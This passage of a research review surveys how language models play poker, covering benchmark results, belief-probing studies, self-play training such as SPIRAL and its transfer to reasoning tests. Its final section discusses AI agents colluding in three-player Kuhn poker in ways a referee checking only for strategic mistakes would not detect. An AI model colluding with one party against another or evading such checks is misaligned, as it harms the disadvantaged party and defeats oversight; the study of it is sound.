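| Qwen3-8B | −69.0 | −71.2 | −74.0 | −70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −73.0 | −121.6 | −74.5 | −128.5 |
| Llama3-8B | −86.7 | −108.5 | −92.0 | −75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −135.5 | −205.8 | −142.8 | −166.7 |

With all four opponents, the rank correlation between the two games is about 0.75. The same four models did best in both Leduc and limit hold'em, although GPT-4o tied with Qwen3-8B for fourth in limit hold'em. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o led in Leduc, but o4-mini and Qwen2.5-72B led in limit hold'em.

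Most of that reshuffling comes from the one opponent that changed, which was CFR+ in Leduc and Deep CFR in limit hold'em. GPT-4.1-mini lost 24 chips to CFR+ and 205 to Deep CFR, while Qwen2.5-72B lost 25 and 57.5. Without those two programs, the correlation rises to 0.95. Their results still matter, though, because a program that aims at equilibrium is the hardest test in either game. The samples are also too small to rank the top three models. Their averages are less than 5 chips apart, and a single hand of limit hold'em could be worth up to 99 chips, enough to move a model's average across the four opponents by 25.

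The size of a model's wins and losses carried over much less well. GPT-4.1-mini went from an average profit of 14 chips to a loss of 47. Only Qwen3-8B had nearly the same result in both games, and it lost between 54 and 75 chips to every opponent. Such steady losses would fit a model that folds most of its hands whoever it plays, which is easy to predict but is weak evidence about skill.

The study's results in Kuhn poker cover only Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training. The researchers tried three training recipes, built from imitation of solver-approved play and two kinds of reward. All three improved the model's results in Kuhn, but one of them lowered its average in Leduc from −47.9 chips to −72.6. The Kuhn results therefore failed to predict that recipe's effect even in a game with six cards. (The paper's table and text differ on which recipe it was.)

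### Full no-limit hold'em

The opponent in Provost and colleagues' benchmark is GTO Wizard AI, a program from a company that sells poker training tools. "GTO" stands for "game theory optimal". The program combines equilibrium-finding with deep learning and computes its strategy during play. Over 150,000 hands, it beat Slumbot, the last champion of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands.

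Every language model lost to it. GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 30.8 and Grok 4 lost about 60. Strong professionals win around 5 big blinds per 100 hands from their opponents. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) measured losses of 13.2 for GPT-5.5 and 17.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 in a later test, from April and May 2026. Language models have improved enormously at poker since GPT-4, so any statement about how well they play should say when they were tested.

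Language models look stronger in small poker games than in full poker. The leading models broke even in Shadarevian and colleagues' solvable games, but that evidently does not mean they break even in hold'em.

Part of the reason is that hold'em gives a model more ways to go wrong before it makes any strategic decision. Provost and colleagues read GPT-5.3's reasoning and found that it misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking unsuited cards for suited ones or the reverse, and carried the error through the rest of the hand. All the models they tested did this to some degree. Li and colleagues relay a worse case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 described its hand as a king and queen with "complete air", meaning a worthless hand, when it held a four and the board showed two more, giving it three fours. A player in Kuhn poker has one card and no suits to confuse, so even a perfect record there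 doesn't show whether a model would make this kind of error in hold'em.

#### What a win rate misses

A benchmark like this one also misses one of the two kinds of mistake that Provost and colleagues distinguish. An expected-value mistake is a move that loses money even against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is a move that is right some of the time but made too often or too rarely. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponent, so it never punishes frequency mistakes.

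In Kuhn poker, a first player who always bets the king, never bluffs and otherwise plays as well as possible loses no more to an equilibrium opponent than a perfect player would. Against a best-responding opponent, the same player loses twice as much as necessary. A benchmark with a fixed equilibrium opponent can therefore miss this weakness.

The language models in the full game also seem to bluff too rarely, as Gemma did in Kuhn poker. When facing an opening bet, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an observant opponent would know that a reraise meant a very strong hand. Provost and colleagues suspect that the models choose actions based only on the hand they hold, not on the whole range of hands they might hold in that position. The two observations come from different models, and nobody has measured GPT-5.3's exploitability in hold'em.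 Still, a researcher could have guessed at this fault from Kuhn poker, whereas the benchmark's win rates would not have revealed it.

### How many hands it takes to show an edge

Luck dominates short poker matches. Suppose a player's results have a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per 100 hands, and the player's true edge is 5 big blinds per 100 hands, about that of a strong professional. After *n* blocks of 100 hands, the average has a standard error of 100/√*n*. To show at 95% confidence that the player is winning, the edge must be at least 1.96 standard errors:

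5 ≥ 1.96 × 100/√*n*, so *n* ≥ (1.96 × 100/5)² ≈ 1,537 blocks

That is about 154,000 hands. Even then, half of such experiments would miss the edge, because the measured average falls below the true average half the time. Detecting the edge 80% of the time would take about 314,000 hands.

Provost and colleagues use AIVAT, a method that estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts that amount without biasing the average. This cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a test needs only a tenth as many hands, or about 15,400 instead of 154,000. That is still three times the 5,000 hands that each model played. The five best models in the benchmark are within 6.3 big blinds of one another, too close to rank from 5,000 hands. Playing more hands would be expensive, since GPT-5.4's 5,000 took 636 hours of running time and cost $1,915.

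Public contests mostly lack such corrections. In PokerBattle.ai, nine models played Texas hold'em against one another for five days, and OpenAI's o3 won. Feedbagel's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists profits of $36,691 for o3 over 3,799 hands, $33,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $28,796 for Grok. tbreak's *AI Bots Played Poker for 5 Days. Here’s Who Won* gives the big blind as $20, so o3 won about 48 big blinds per 100 hands and Grok about 38.

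With the standard deviation from the example, the margin of error on each of those figures is about 32. The result is decent evidence that o3 was better than the average player at those tables, but not that the first-place model was better than the third. The true margin of error could well be wider, since players had $100,000 each, or 5,000 big blinds, and deep stacks allow very large pots. Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, and the top three models together won $99,128, so the final order may depend heavily on which of them happened to be in the pot when Llama 4 lost its chips. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that most of the models handled the game well but struggled with bluffing, position and basic arithmetic.

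Weak opponents can also make a model's edge look huge. In *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), six models played matches of 1,000 hands, and GPT-5.2 came first, winning 143 big blinds per 100 hands. No professional wins at close to that rate against competent opponents, so the figure mainly reflects how badly the other models played.

Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run the best-known contest, and added heads-up no-limit hold'em to their Game Arena in February 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced three days of livestreams, beginning with the top eight models and ending with a final between two. Kelly said Google's Gemini models topped the rankings for chess and for Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, but did not claim this for poker, whose full leaderboard was still two days away. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings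 for strategic board games* nevertheless put them at the top of "all rankings".

A blog post by Big Al (2026), *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions*, lists an interview whose title gives the size of Google's poker experiment as 900,000 hands. If those hands had been divided equally among all pairs of ten models, each model would have played 180,000, enough to detect an edge of 5 big blinds over the other models. Each pair would have played only 20,000 hands, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 big blinds without a correction for luck.

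A contest can have a large total number of hands but few for each agent. dev.fun (2026), a company that runs contests between AI agents, reported 1.2 million hands in the first week of its Poker Arena, played by more than 30,000 agents at tables of up to six. That is an average of at most about 240 hands per agent. The agents also differed in their prompts, memory and access to solvers, so a good result in the open contest would not show that an agent's language model was good.

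Some contests also report the models' playing styles, and these findings conflict too. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* found no dominant style, since GPT-5.2 did well playing many hands and Gemini 3 Flash did well playing few. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues found that the leading models favoured balanced or aggressive play while weaker ones were more defensive. But their models wrote programs to play poker instead of playing the hands themselves, so programming ability affected the ranking.

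A ladder contest from Softmax comes closest to testing whether play in small poker predicts play in full poker. It covers Kuhn, Leduc, heads-up hold'em and six-player hold'em. Each entry is a prompt for a Claude model, which makes all the decisions. Each pair of hands uses the same shuffled deck with the seats rotated, which cancels much of the luck. The ladder measures exploitability exactly in Kuhn and Leduc, but it combines all four games into one rating. Separate ratings would show whether the prompts that do best in Kuhn also do best in hold'em.

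### Where observation, belief and action come apart

Even if scores do not carry over from small poker to full poker, the small game could still be useful for studying an underlying fault, provided both games expose it. Sobotka and colleagues looked for such a fault inside three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

Their classifiers were linear probes, which predict the opponent's card from a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden state at a middle layer, just before the model chooses its move. The researchers call the probe's prediction the model's "internal belief" and the model's answer when asked about the card its "verbal belief". They use "belief" as a technical term, without claiming that the model is conscious.

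A probe that reads a model's hidden state might work out the answer itself from facts the model had only copied from the prompt. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues gave the same kind of predictor only the raw information in the prompt. In the repeated matrix games, this predictor stayed near chance on the two hardest quantities, the equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the probes on the hidden state did better, which suggests that the models had done some of the inference.

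#### Beliefs that stop updating

A player should revise a belief whenever an opponent acts. In Kuhn poker, a second player holding the queen starts with even odds between a king and a jack, and after an equilibrium bet should move to 3 to 1 in favour of the king. Bayes' rule requires the logarithm of the odds to change by

log[probability of the action with one card / probability of the action with the other]

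which here is log 3. Sobotka and colleagues correlated the models' actual changes with the required ones. The internal beliefs began fairly close to the rule, but the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of the matrix games and by the third turn in the enlarged Kuhn poker. The changes also became too small.

A hand of standard Kuhn poker has at most three actions, so this decline has little time to appear. Hold'em has four rounds of betting. If the same decline occurs there, Kuhn poker would understate it.

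#### Beliefs that do not reach the move

Sobotka and colleagues next altered the hidden state. They pushed it in the direction that the probe associated with a stronger opposing card, then compared the model's move with the move it made when the opponent really had such a card. The equivalent intervention in the matrix games brought play closer to the target in about 70% of trials, but for gpt-oss in Kuhn poker it did so in around 50%, no better than chance.

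The estimate that acting on decoded beliefs would raise payoffs in about 95% of games comes only from the matrix games. In those games, Llama's play covered 34% of the distance between random choice and optimal play, and acting on the decoded belief would have covered 96% of the remaining distance. Nobody has made the corresponding estimate for the enlarged Kuhn poker or for hold'em.

Some of this loss arose because the models preferred the action labelled A. They often chose A with a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response, but chose B much less reliably when B was best. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter, not the order of the options. This bias may not carry over to poker, where moves have names like "fold" and "raise". Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias but did not consistently raise payoffs.

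Stronger models do better, but only to a point. In GPT-5.4 mini, which the researchers could judge only by its behaviour, the gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. A game as small as Kuhn poker, which never offers more than two moves at a time, could therefore make it look as if the gap had gone.

#### Is it the same fault in every game?

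*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* describes three faults in the models' written reasoning: reliance on rules of thumb, factual errors, and a "knowing–doing gap". The last sounds identical to the fault seen in small poker. In the paper's example, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned correctly that a three and a ten of different suits was a weak hand that it should fold, but then raised. In an example of factual error, GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be weak and preferred to fold, although the hand wins about 60% of the time.

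The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini score 20 samples of reasoning from each of five models, from 0 to 2 on each fault. The scores in Leduc and limit hold'em differed by less than 0.3 on every measure, and the five models ranked in the same overall order in both games. This is the best evidence that the quality of a model's reasoning carries over from small poker to a larger version. But the sample is small, and GPT-4.1-mini was one of the models being tested.

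In both games, every model scored highest on consistency between its reasoning and its move, so by this measure the knowing–doing gap was the smallest of the three problems. This does not contradict Sobotka and colleagues, who compared the move with the model's hidden state rather than its written reasoning. A model can act exactly as its written reasoning suggests even when that reasoning leaves out information in its hidden state.

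The evidence therefore most widely supports the earlier fault, between what the model observes and what it states. This fault appears as wrong guesses about hidden cards in the enlarged Kuhn poker, misjudged hand strength in Leduc and limit hold'em, and misread cards in no-limit. These errors may have different causes. Misreading a visible suit is a simpler failure than misjudging an opponent's card from the betting, which requires inference. Probing a model's hidden state during full hold'em would show whether it had encoded the correct cards when it described the wrong ones.

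### What solvers and expert rules change

A model can also play with help from an external solver. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to send each decision to a solver, which returned a recommended move and supporting figures such as the hand's chance of winning. The model's average result against the four programs rose from −73.0 to +6.8 chips in Leduc and from −121.6 to +45.0 in limit hold'em. It lost only 3 chips to CFR+ and 5 to Deep CFR, and the researchers attribute these losses to occasional errors in calling the solver.

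This approach carried over to the larger game because the solver also worked there. The model only had to ask the solver for a move and repeat it, which depends little on the size of the game. Training the same model on a solver's moves and regrets, without giving it the solver during play, helped much less. It still lost an average of 40.5 chips in Leduc and 77.6 in limit hold'em. Reasoning that sounds professional is also poor evidence of professional play. In Leduc, the trained model's reasoning scored 1.93 out of 2 for avoiding rules of thumb, above the 1.80 scored by o4-mini, which played much better.

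Li and colleagues claim that their system, PokerSkill, plays full no-limit hold'em at expert level without training or a solver. It combines a language model with rules written by experienced players. At each decision, ordinary code identifies the hand and the type of board, summarises the betting, and retrieves the relevant advice from a library covering 23 classes of hand and about 60 patterns of betting. The code also keeps a budget for attack and defence. For example, a pair made with the highest card on the board can typically support two rounds of betting, and each bet uses up part of the budget according to its size. The model then chooses among the moves that remain.

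The results against GTO Wizard AI, in big blinds per 100 hands with one standard error, were as follows.

| Player | On its own | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| The rules, with no language model | −13.2 ± 1.9 | |
| Slumbot | −19.4 ± 4.1 | |

The improvement is large for all three models, though the uncertainty is greater than it looks. For Claude Opus 4.6 on its own, Provost and colleagues give an error of 8.6, about twice the figure Li and colleagues quote from them. The claim of "expert-level" play rests mainly on losing less than Slumbot, the 2018 champion, and even the best combination still loses to GTO Wizard AI. The claim "without solvers" is true only during play, because the rules include tables of how often to raise, call or fold each starting hand.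 The rules' writers based these tables on knowledge of equilibrium play, much of which comes from solvers.

Without a language model, the rules did exactly as well as GPT-5.5 did on its own, even though this version always took the first move the rules allowed. GPT-5.5 and the rules together did 7.5 big blinds better than either alone, which is more than chance would easily explain. The two Claude models improved on the rules alone by 5.2 and 4.5 big blinds, but these gains could be luck, so it is not yet clear that either model added anything to the rules.

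Li and colleagues attribute the models' weakness to a "decision-binding problem", in which a model can explain pot odds or bluffing when asked but fails to pick the idea that should guide its play in the current hand. This would be closely related to the gap between belief and action. Their experiment can't isolate the problem, however, because PokerSkill supplies expert advice, removes many bad moves from the list and, at the same time, tells the model what hand it holds, which prevents misreadings. Giving a model only the correct description of its hand, with no advice and every legal move still open, would show how much of the loss comes from misreading the cards.

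## Does training on small poker games improve reasoning elsewhere?

Training on a small poker game could improve a language model's reasoning on other tasks, even if the game predicts little about full poker. Several research groups have trained models on Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, and similar games, then tested them on mathematics, science questions and unfamiliar games.

The best-known attempt is *SPIRAL* (2025). Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models on Kuhn poker, tic-tac-toe and Simple Negotiation, a game in which two players who value five resources differently propose trades. Most of the models were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to follow instructions.

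### How SPIRAL trains a model

SPIRAL uses self-play, in which one model plays both sides of a game. On each turn, the prompt describes the game and the model's current role, and the model writes out its reasoning and gives a move. The software carries out the move and passes the turn to the other role. When the game ends, the winner receives +1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw.

This reward is the same for a win by one chip as for a win by two, so even perfect training may not lead to the equilibrium strategy for Kuhn poker, which is calculated for players trying to win as many chips as possible. In Simple Negotiation, a trade can leave both players better off, but under this reward one player still succeeds only if the other fails.

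A plain policy gradient would make everything the winner wrote more likely and everything the loser wrote less likely. In tic-tac-toe, however, the first player has an advantage and would get credit for it. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of results, called a baseline, for each role in each game. After a result *R*, it updates the baseline *b* and calculates the advantage *A*, which measures how much better the player did than usual:

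b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe has averaged 0.4. If the first player wins, the baseline moves to 0.43 and the win counts for 0.57. If the first player loses, the baseline drops to 0.33 and the loss counts for −1.33. An upset therefore changes the model more than twice as much as an expected win. The full update follows the gradient

∇J = E[Σₚ Σₜ Aₚ · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ, p, G)]

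Here yₜ is the whole response at turn *t*, sₜ is the state of the game, *p* is the player's role, *G* is the game, and π is the probability the model gives the response. The inner sum covers only player *p*'s turns. Training raises or lowers the probability of the reasoning along with the move, so a sound argument in a lost game becomes less likely.

Without the separate baselines, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

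### Results on reasoning tests

Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks: six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science, and one covering many academic subjects. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model to imitate 25,000 winning game records from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

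| Training | Average score on eight benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitation, Kuhn poker only | 37.4 |
| Imitation, three games | 39.7 |
| Self-play, negotiation only | 40.0 |
| Self-play, tic-tac-toe only | 41.3 |
| Self-play, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | 41.3 |
| Self-play, Kuhn poker only | 43.4 |
| Self-play, three games | 44.5 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the score by 9.4 points, compared with 10.5 for all three games. Doubling the number of game records to imitate did not change the average score. Over three random starts, self-play on three games averaged 44.5 and imitation averaged 39.6, with margins of about half a point, so the gap is probably real. It is less clear that three games are better than Kuhn poker alone, since adding only tic-tac-toe to Kuhn poker lowered the score.

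Gains varied widely between models. Training on three games added 10.1 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 8.0 for Octothinker-8B-Base, a Llama-based model with extra mathematical training. It added only 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a Qwen model already trained to reason using DeepSeek's outputs.

### Do habits from poker carry over to mathematics?

Liu and colleagues argue that the games teach general habits of reasoning. For example, working out the expected value (average result) of calling a bet takes the same kind of calculation as many probability problems. They had GPT-4.1 look for three such habits in 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics attempts. A search for patterns appeared in 35% of the games and 45% of the attempts, and expected-value calculation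 in 78% and 28%.

The figures that Liu and colleagues call transfer rates may not measure transfer, because a habit can be common in both poker and mathematics without having moved from one to the other. Mathematicians, for example, divide problems into cases without learning this from poker. Calculating expected values, the habit most closely tied to poker, appeared least often in mathematics. Liu and colleagues do show that the habits became more common as mathematics scores rose from 31.2 to 39.6. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if training simply made the model write longer, more orderly answers.

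### Could almost any reward have done it?

The main rival explanation is that reinforcement learning brings out ability the model already has, and that the games matter little. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model can improve even when the rewards don't favour correct answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for correct answers raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 29.1 points. Rewarding each response at random, with a probability of one half, raised it by 21.4 points, rewarding particular wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the requested format by 13.8.

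A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues point to its tendency to write Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training increased the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were meaningless.

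A later version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. With a limit of 20%, a word with probability 0.9 can fall only to 0.72, but it can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Random rewards push in both directions equally often, but the limit blocks more of the downward pushes, so behaviours that are already common become more common.

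Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation, that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problems. When Wu and colleagues generated fresh arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, treats the cause as unsettled and lists a third possibility, that stronger models may benefit more from any kind of training.

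#### SPIRAL's controls

This objection could apply to SPIRAL because its largest gains came mainly from Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern of memorisation as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. SPIRAL also uses a clipping limit of 20%, so the clipping effect could occur there too.

Liu and colleagues did include useful controls. They tested models outside the Qwen family and trained some models on Kuhn poker against fixed opponents instead of copies of themselves. The results show that not every form of reinforcement learning on these games helps. Training against a fixed Gemini model left the average at 33.4, slightly below the untrained model's 34.0, and training against a fixed Mistral model lowered it to 29.6. Random opponents caused training to collapse.

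They argue that these failures rule out spurious rewards, but training against a fixed opponent is a different test from training with random rewards. Early in training, the model won none of its games against Gemini. When every result is a loss, the baseline soon matches it and the advantage is close to zero, so the model has little to learn from. Self-play always rewards one side of a decisive game and penalises the other, however badly both play, and in this respect it is much more like a random reward than a fixed opponent is.

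A better control would keep the self-play games and choose the winner by a coin toss. Another would reward the model only for giving a legal move in the right format. SPIRAL includes neither control. Testing other model families can't replace them, because the effect of random rewards also varies within a family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave different training stages of the same OLMo-2 model identical responses and random rewards, and the results differed between stages.

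SPIRAL's results also suggest that training on games and training on mathematics bring out much of the same ability. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0 to 46.0, a gain of 12.0 points. Training on games first and mathematics second raised it to 46.5, and the reverse order raised it to 48.1. If games and mathematics had taught separate skills, the combined gain should have been larger, given that games alone added 10.5 points and mathematics alone added 12.0, although high scores are also harder to raise. The instruction-trained version of Qwen3-4B, which started at about 74, gained only about one point from the games.

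Much of the improvement in the Qwen base models therefore probably came from abilities they already had, which training made easier to use. The evidence does not show how much, and Llama's 2-point gain is too small to settle the question.

### Better reasoning or more games?

Two later projects tried to improve on SPIRAL. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, kept the three games but changed what the model learns from. A remark such as "king beats queen" is useful only in cards, while listing cases and comparing expected values is useful almost anywhere. They had GPT-4 score the reasoning in each game and calculated a new advantage:

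A_new = A_game × φ + 0.2ψ

The coefficient φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. The term ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent over the game. φ scales the effect of the game's result on the model, from no effect at 0 to the full effect at 1, so reasoning that scores 1 in a lost game receives the full penalty. φ alone therefore favours abstract reasoning only if such reasoning tends to win.

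Feng and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 50% to 60% on another, AMC 2023. The AIME has 30 problems, so the model went from three correct answers to six. When Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL, it scored 45% on AMC 2023, below the untrained model, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a gain of 19.2 points on that test. Liu and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, and the two groups used different hardware and evaluation settings, but such a large discrepancy is a reason to doubt the exact size of SPIRAL's effect.

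*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of games instead. One language model wrote rules for new games based on SPIRAL's three, and another wrote the code. A model from a different family coded the same rules independently, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions gave different outcomes. This produced 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three made 29 game families with hundreds of variants. The researchers first trained models to imitate Qwen3-32B's play and reasoning, then trained them further through self-play.

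The imitation stage allows a fair comparison between kinds of data, because the same teacher produced them all and the training budget was the same for each. The table shows average scores on 13 benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained on games | Three SPIRAL games | GameSmith games | Reasoning problems without games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
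| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 53.7 |

Every model did better after training on more varied games than on the original three. Li and colleagues also varied the number of game families while keeping the number of recorded games constant. The average score for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23, with the largest gain between four and eight. With all 29 families, using more than about 1,000 recorded games added almost nothing. A wider range of games therefore improves scores on reasoning tests more than further practice at the same games.

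Most of this improvement did not require games. Training on ordinary reasoning problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 15.3 points, compared with 17.0 for the GameSmith games, and it helped Mistral-Nemo much more than the games did. Compared with SPIRAL's games, the new games helped Qwen3-4B-Base most in mathematics, where its score was 6.1 points higher, while its logic score was 2.1 points lower. Li and colleagues suggest that the mathematics advantage came from arithmetic, since many of the new games score hands or inventories by adding numbers. This is useful practice for a mathematics test but has little to do with bluffing or bargaining.

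GameSmith also includes a format control, which kept the games and the required answer format but removed the teacher's reasoning. This lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 28.8, so the format alone does not explain the gains from imitation. However, the control also taught the model to answer without thinking, and it did not test self-play with meaningless rewards. Self-play added less than imitation had. With a baseline that shares information between similar games, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 62.5 to 64.9 and GLM-4-9B from 65.1 to 65.4.

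### Gains in strategic play

A higher mathematics score is not direct evidence of how a model will bargain with a supplier or whether it will collude with a competitor. Results from other games are the relevant ones, and SPIRAL's look impressive at first. Liu and colleagues measured how often their models beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the table, "ordinary instruct model" means a model that had standard instruction training but was not trained on SPIRAL's games.

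| Game | Base model | Ordinary instruct model | Kuhn-only SPIRAL | Three-game SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Snake (unseen) | 7.8% | 25.2% | 27.7% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice (unseen) | 0.2% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception (unseen) | 49.6% | 75.5% | 81.6% | 84.0% |

In Pig Dice, players decide when to stop rolling before they lose their points for the turn, and in Truth and Deception one player tries to mislead the other about a fact. The Kuhn-only model improved greatly at both, but the ordinary instruct model did nearly as well, and it matched the Kuhn-only model exactly at Kuhn poker. A player choosing random legal moves won 31.3% of its Kuhn games, more than the base model did, and before training, games lasted fewer than two moves on average. The base model was therefore probably losing many games by giving invalid moves, so part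 of what it learned in training was how to make valid ones.

Matches between models that had each trained on one game provide better evidence of skill. The poker specialist won 91.7% of its Pig Dice games against the other two specialists. When Kuhn poker was enlarged from three cards to five, the three-game model's win rate fell only from 53.9% to 50.1%, while that of the model trained by imitation fell from 43.6% to 28.6%. Self-play seems to have taught something more flexible than a list of moves, at least for a slightly larger version of the same game.

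In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training that included Kuhn poker improves play in Leduc hold'em. They trained Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained to follow instructions, on Kuhn poker, tic-tac-toe and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In Kuhn poker, the model's reward was the number of chips it won or lost. Its performance improved by 28.7% in Leduc and by 22.9% in a larger Hanabi, neither of which it had trained on. The opponents in the competitive tests were strong search programs or equilibrium players, so the Leduc result, like the hold'em benchmark scores, does not show whether the model became hard to exploit.

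In the same study, Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained only on Kuhn poker barely improved on mathematics and question-answering tests, from an average of 60.7 to 61.4, although their specialist models did improve at games. Because performance at games can improve with little change in these test scores, researchers have to measure strategic behaviour directly to find out whether poker training changes it.

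### When games teach the wrong lesson

Practice can also make strategic behaviour worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four language models play a series of games that ended with ten rounds of a public goods game. Players put tokens into a shared pot, which grows by 60% before they divide it. Each token returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it, so a player earns more by keeping it, but everyone does better if all contribute. Players could also pay to punish one another, which can make cooperation worthwhile.

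The earlier games were two versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a shorter public goods game without punishment. In all of them, refusing to cooperate is the equilibrium. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote lessons from the results, and the researchers added the lessons to the players' prompts. Groups that played the whole series earned an average of 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by groups with no preparation.

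Madmoun and Lahlou call the cause "learned pessimism". In one example, a model did not cooperate even in the first round because it predicted betrayal based on the earlier games. When the researchers replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully, average earnings rose to 251.1 and pessimistic reasoning fell from 62% of the responses they examined to under 5%. The damage therefore came from the lessons drawn from the games, not from the games themselves. Neutral advice may not have restored cooperation, however, because the reported cooperation rate was 0% with both kinds of lesson. Some of the difference in earnings may have come from less punishment.

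This experiment changed only the models' prompts, and none of its games was poker. Madmoun and Lahlou also did not test a series that began with cooperative games. The result still suggests a risk in training on zero-sum games such as Kuhn poker. A model could learn to treat every counterpart as an opponent, which would be harmful in a negotiation where both sides can gain.

MARSHAL offers some evidence that training on zero-sum games does not generally make models less cooperative, since a model trained only on tic-tac-toe also improved at a small version of Hanabi. But Hanabi players share every reward, so they have no reason to betray one another. Testing SPIRAL's models on the public goods game before and after training would show whether self-play on zero-sum games makes them less cooperative when they could gain by betraying others.

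## How does collusion work in a poker game, and how is it measured?

An AI agent can do harm by cooperating with one party at the expense of another. Two-player poker has no third player to exploit, so researchers study collusion in versions with at least three players.

### What a third player changes

Three-player Kuhn poker uses four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and keeps the one-chip ante and one-chip bet of the two-player game. Each player in turn may check or bet, and once somebody bets, the other two must call or fold. The highest card among the players who have not folded wins the pot.

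A complete set of strategies for three-player Kuhn poker has 48 probabilities, one for each player, card and betting situation. In *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (2013), Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant showed that obvious rules, such as never calling with the 1, fix 21 of them. They then found a family of equilibria by studying strategies produced by a version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). In all of these equilibria, the first player starts by checking, whatever the card.

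The second player then has an unusual choice. In the simplest version, they bet the 1 and the 2 with probability β each and the 4 with probability 4β, where β can take any value from 0 to 1/4. With κ = 1/24, the probability of each possible deal, the average results in chips per hand are

first player: −κ(1/2 + β)

second player: −κ/2

third player: κ(1 + β)

The second player's result does not depend on β. Raising β from 0 to 1/4 transfers 1/96 of a chip per hand from the first player to the third. This increases the first player's loss by half, from 1/48 to 1/32 of a chip, and the first player cannot prevent it by changing their own strategy. If the second and third players share their winnings afterwards, they are colluding, but a referee who looked only for strategic mistakes would not detect it, because neither player has departed from equilibrium.

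With three players, equilibrium strategies are also no longer interchangeable. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can take their strategies from different equilibria and the result is still an equilibrium. Szafron and colleagues give a three-player case where this fails. The second player sometimes bluffs with the 1 but never with the 2, as in an equilibrium where the third player also bluffs with the 1. If the third player instead follows a different equilibrium and bluffs with the 2, the second player loses 1/32 of a chip per hand rather than 1/48, even though each player is using a strategy from some equilibrium.

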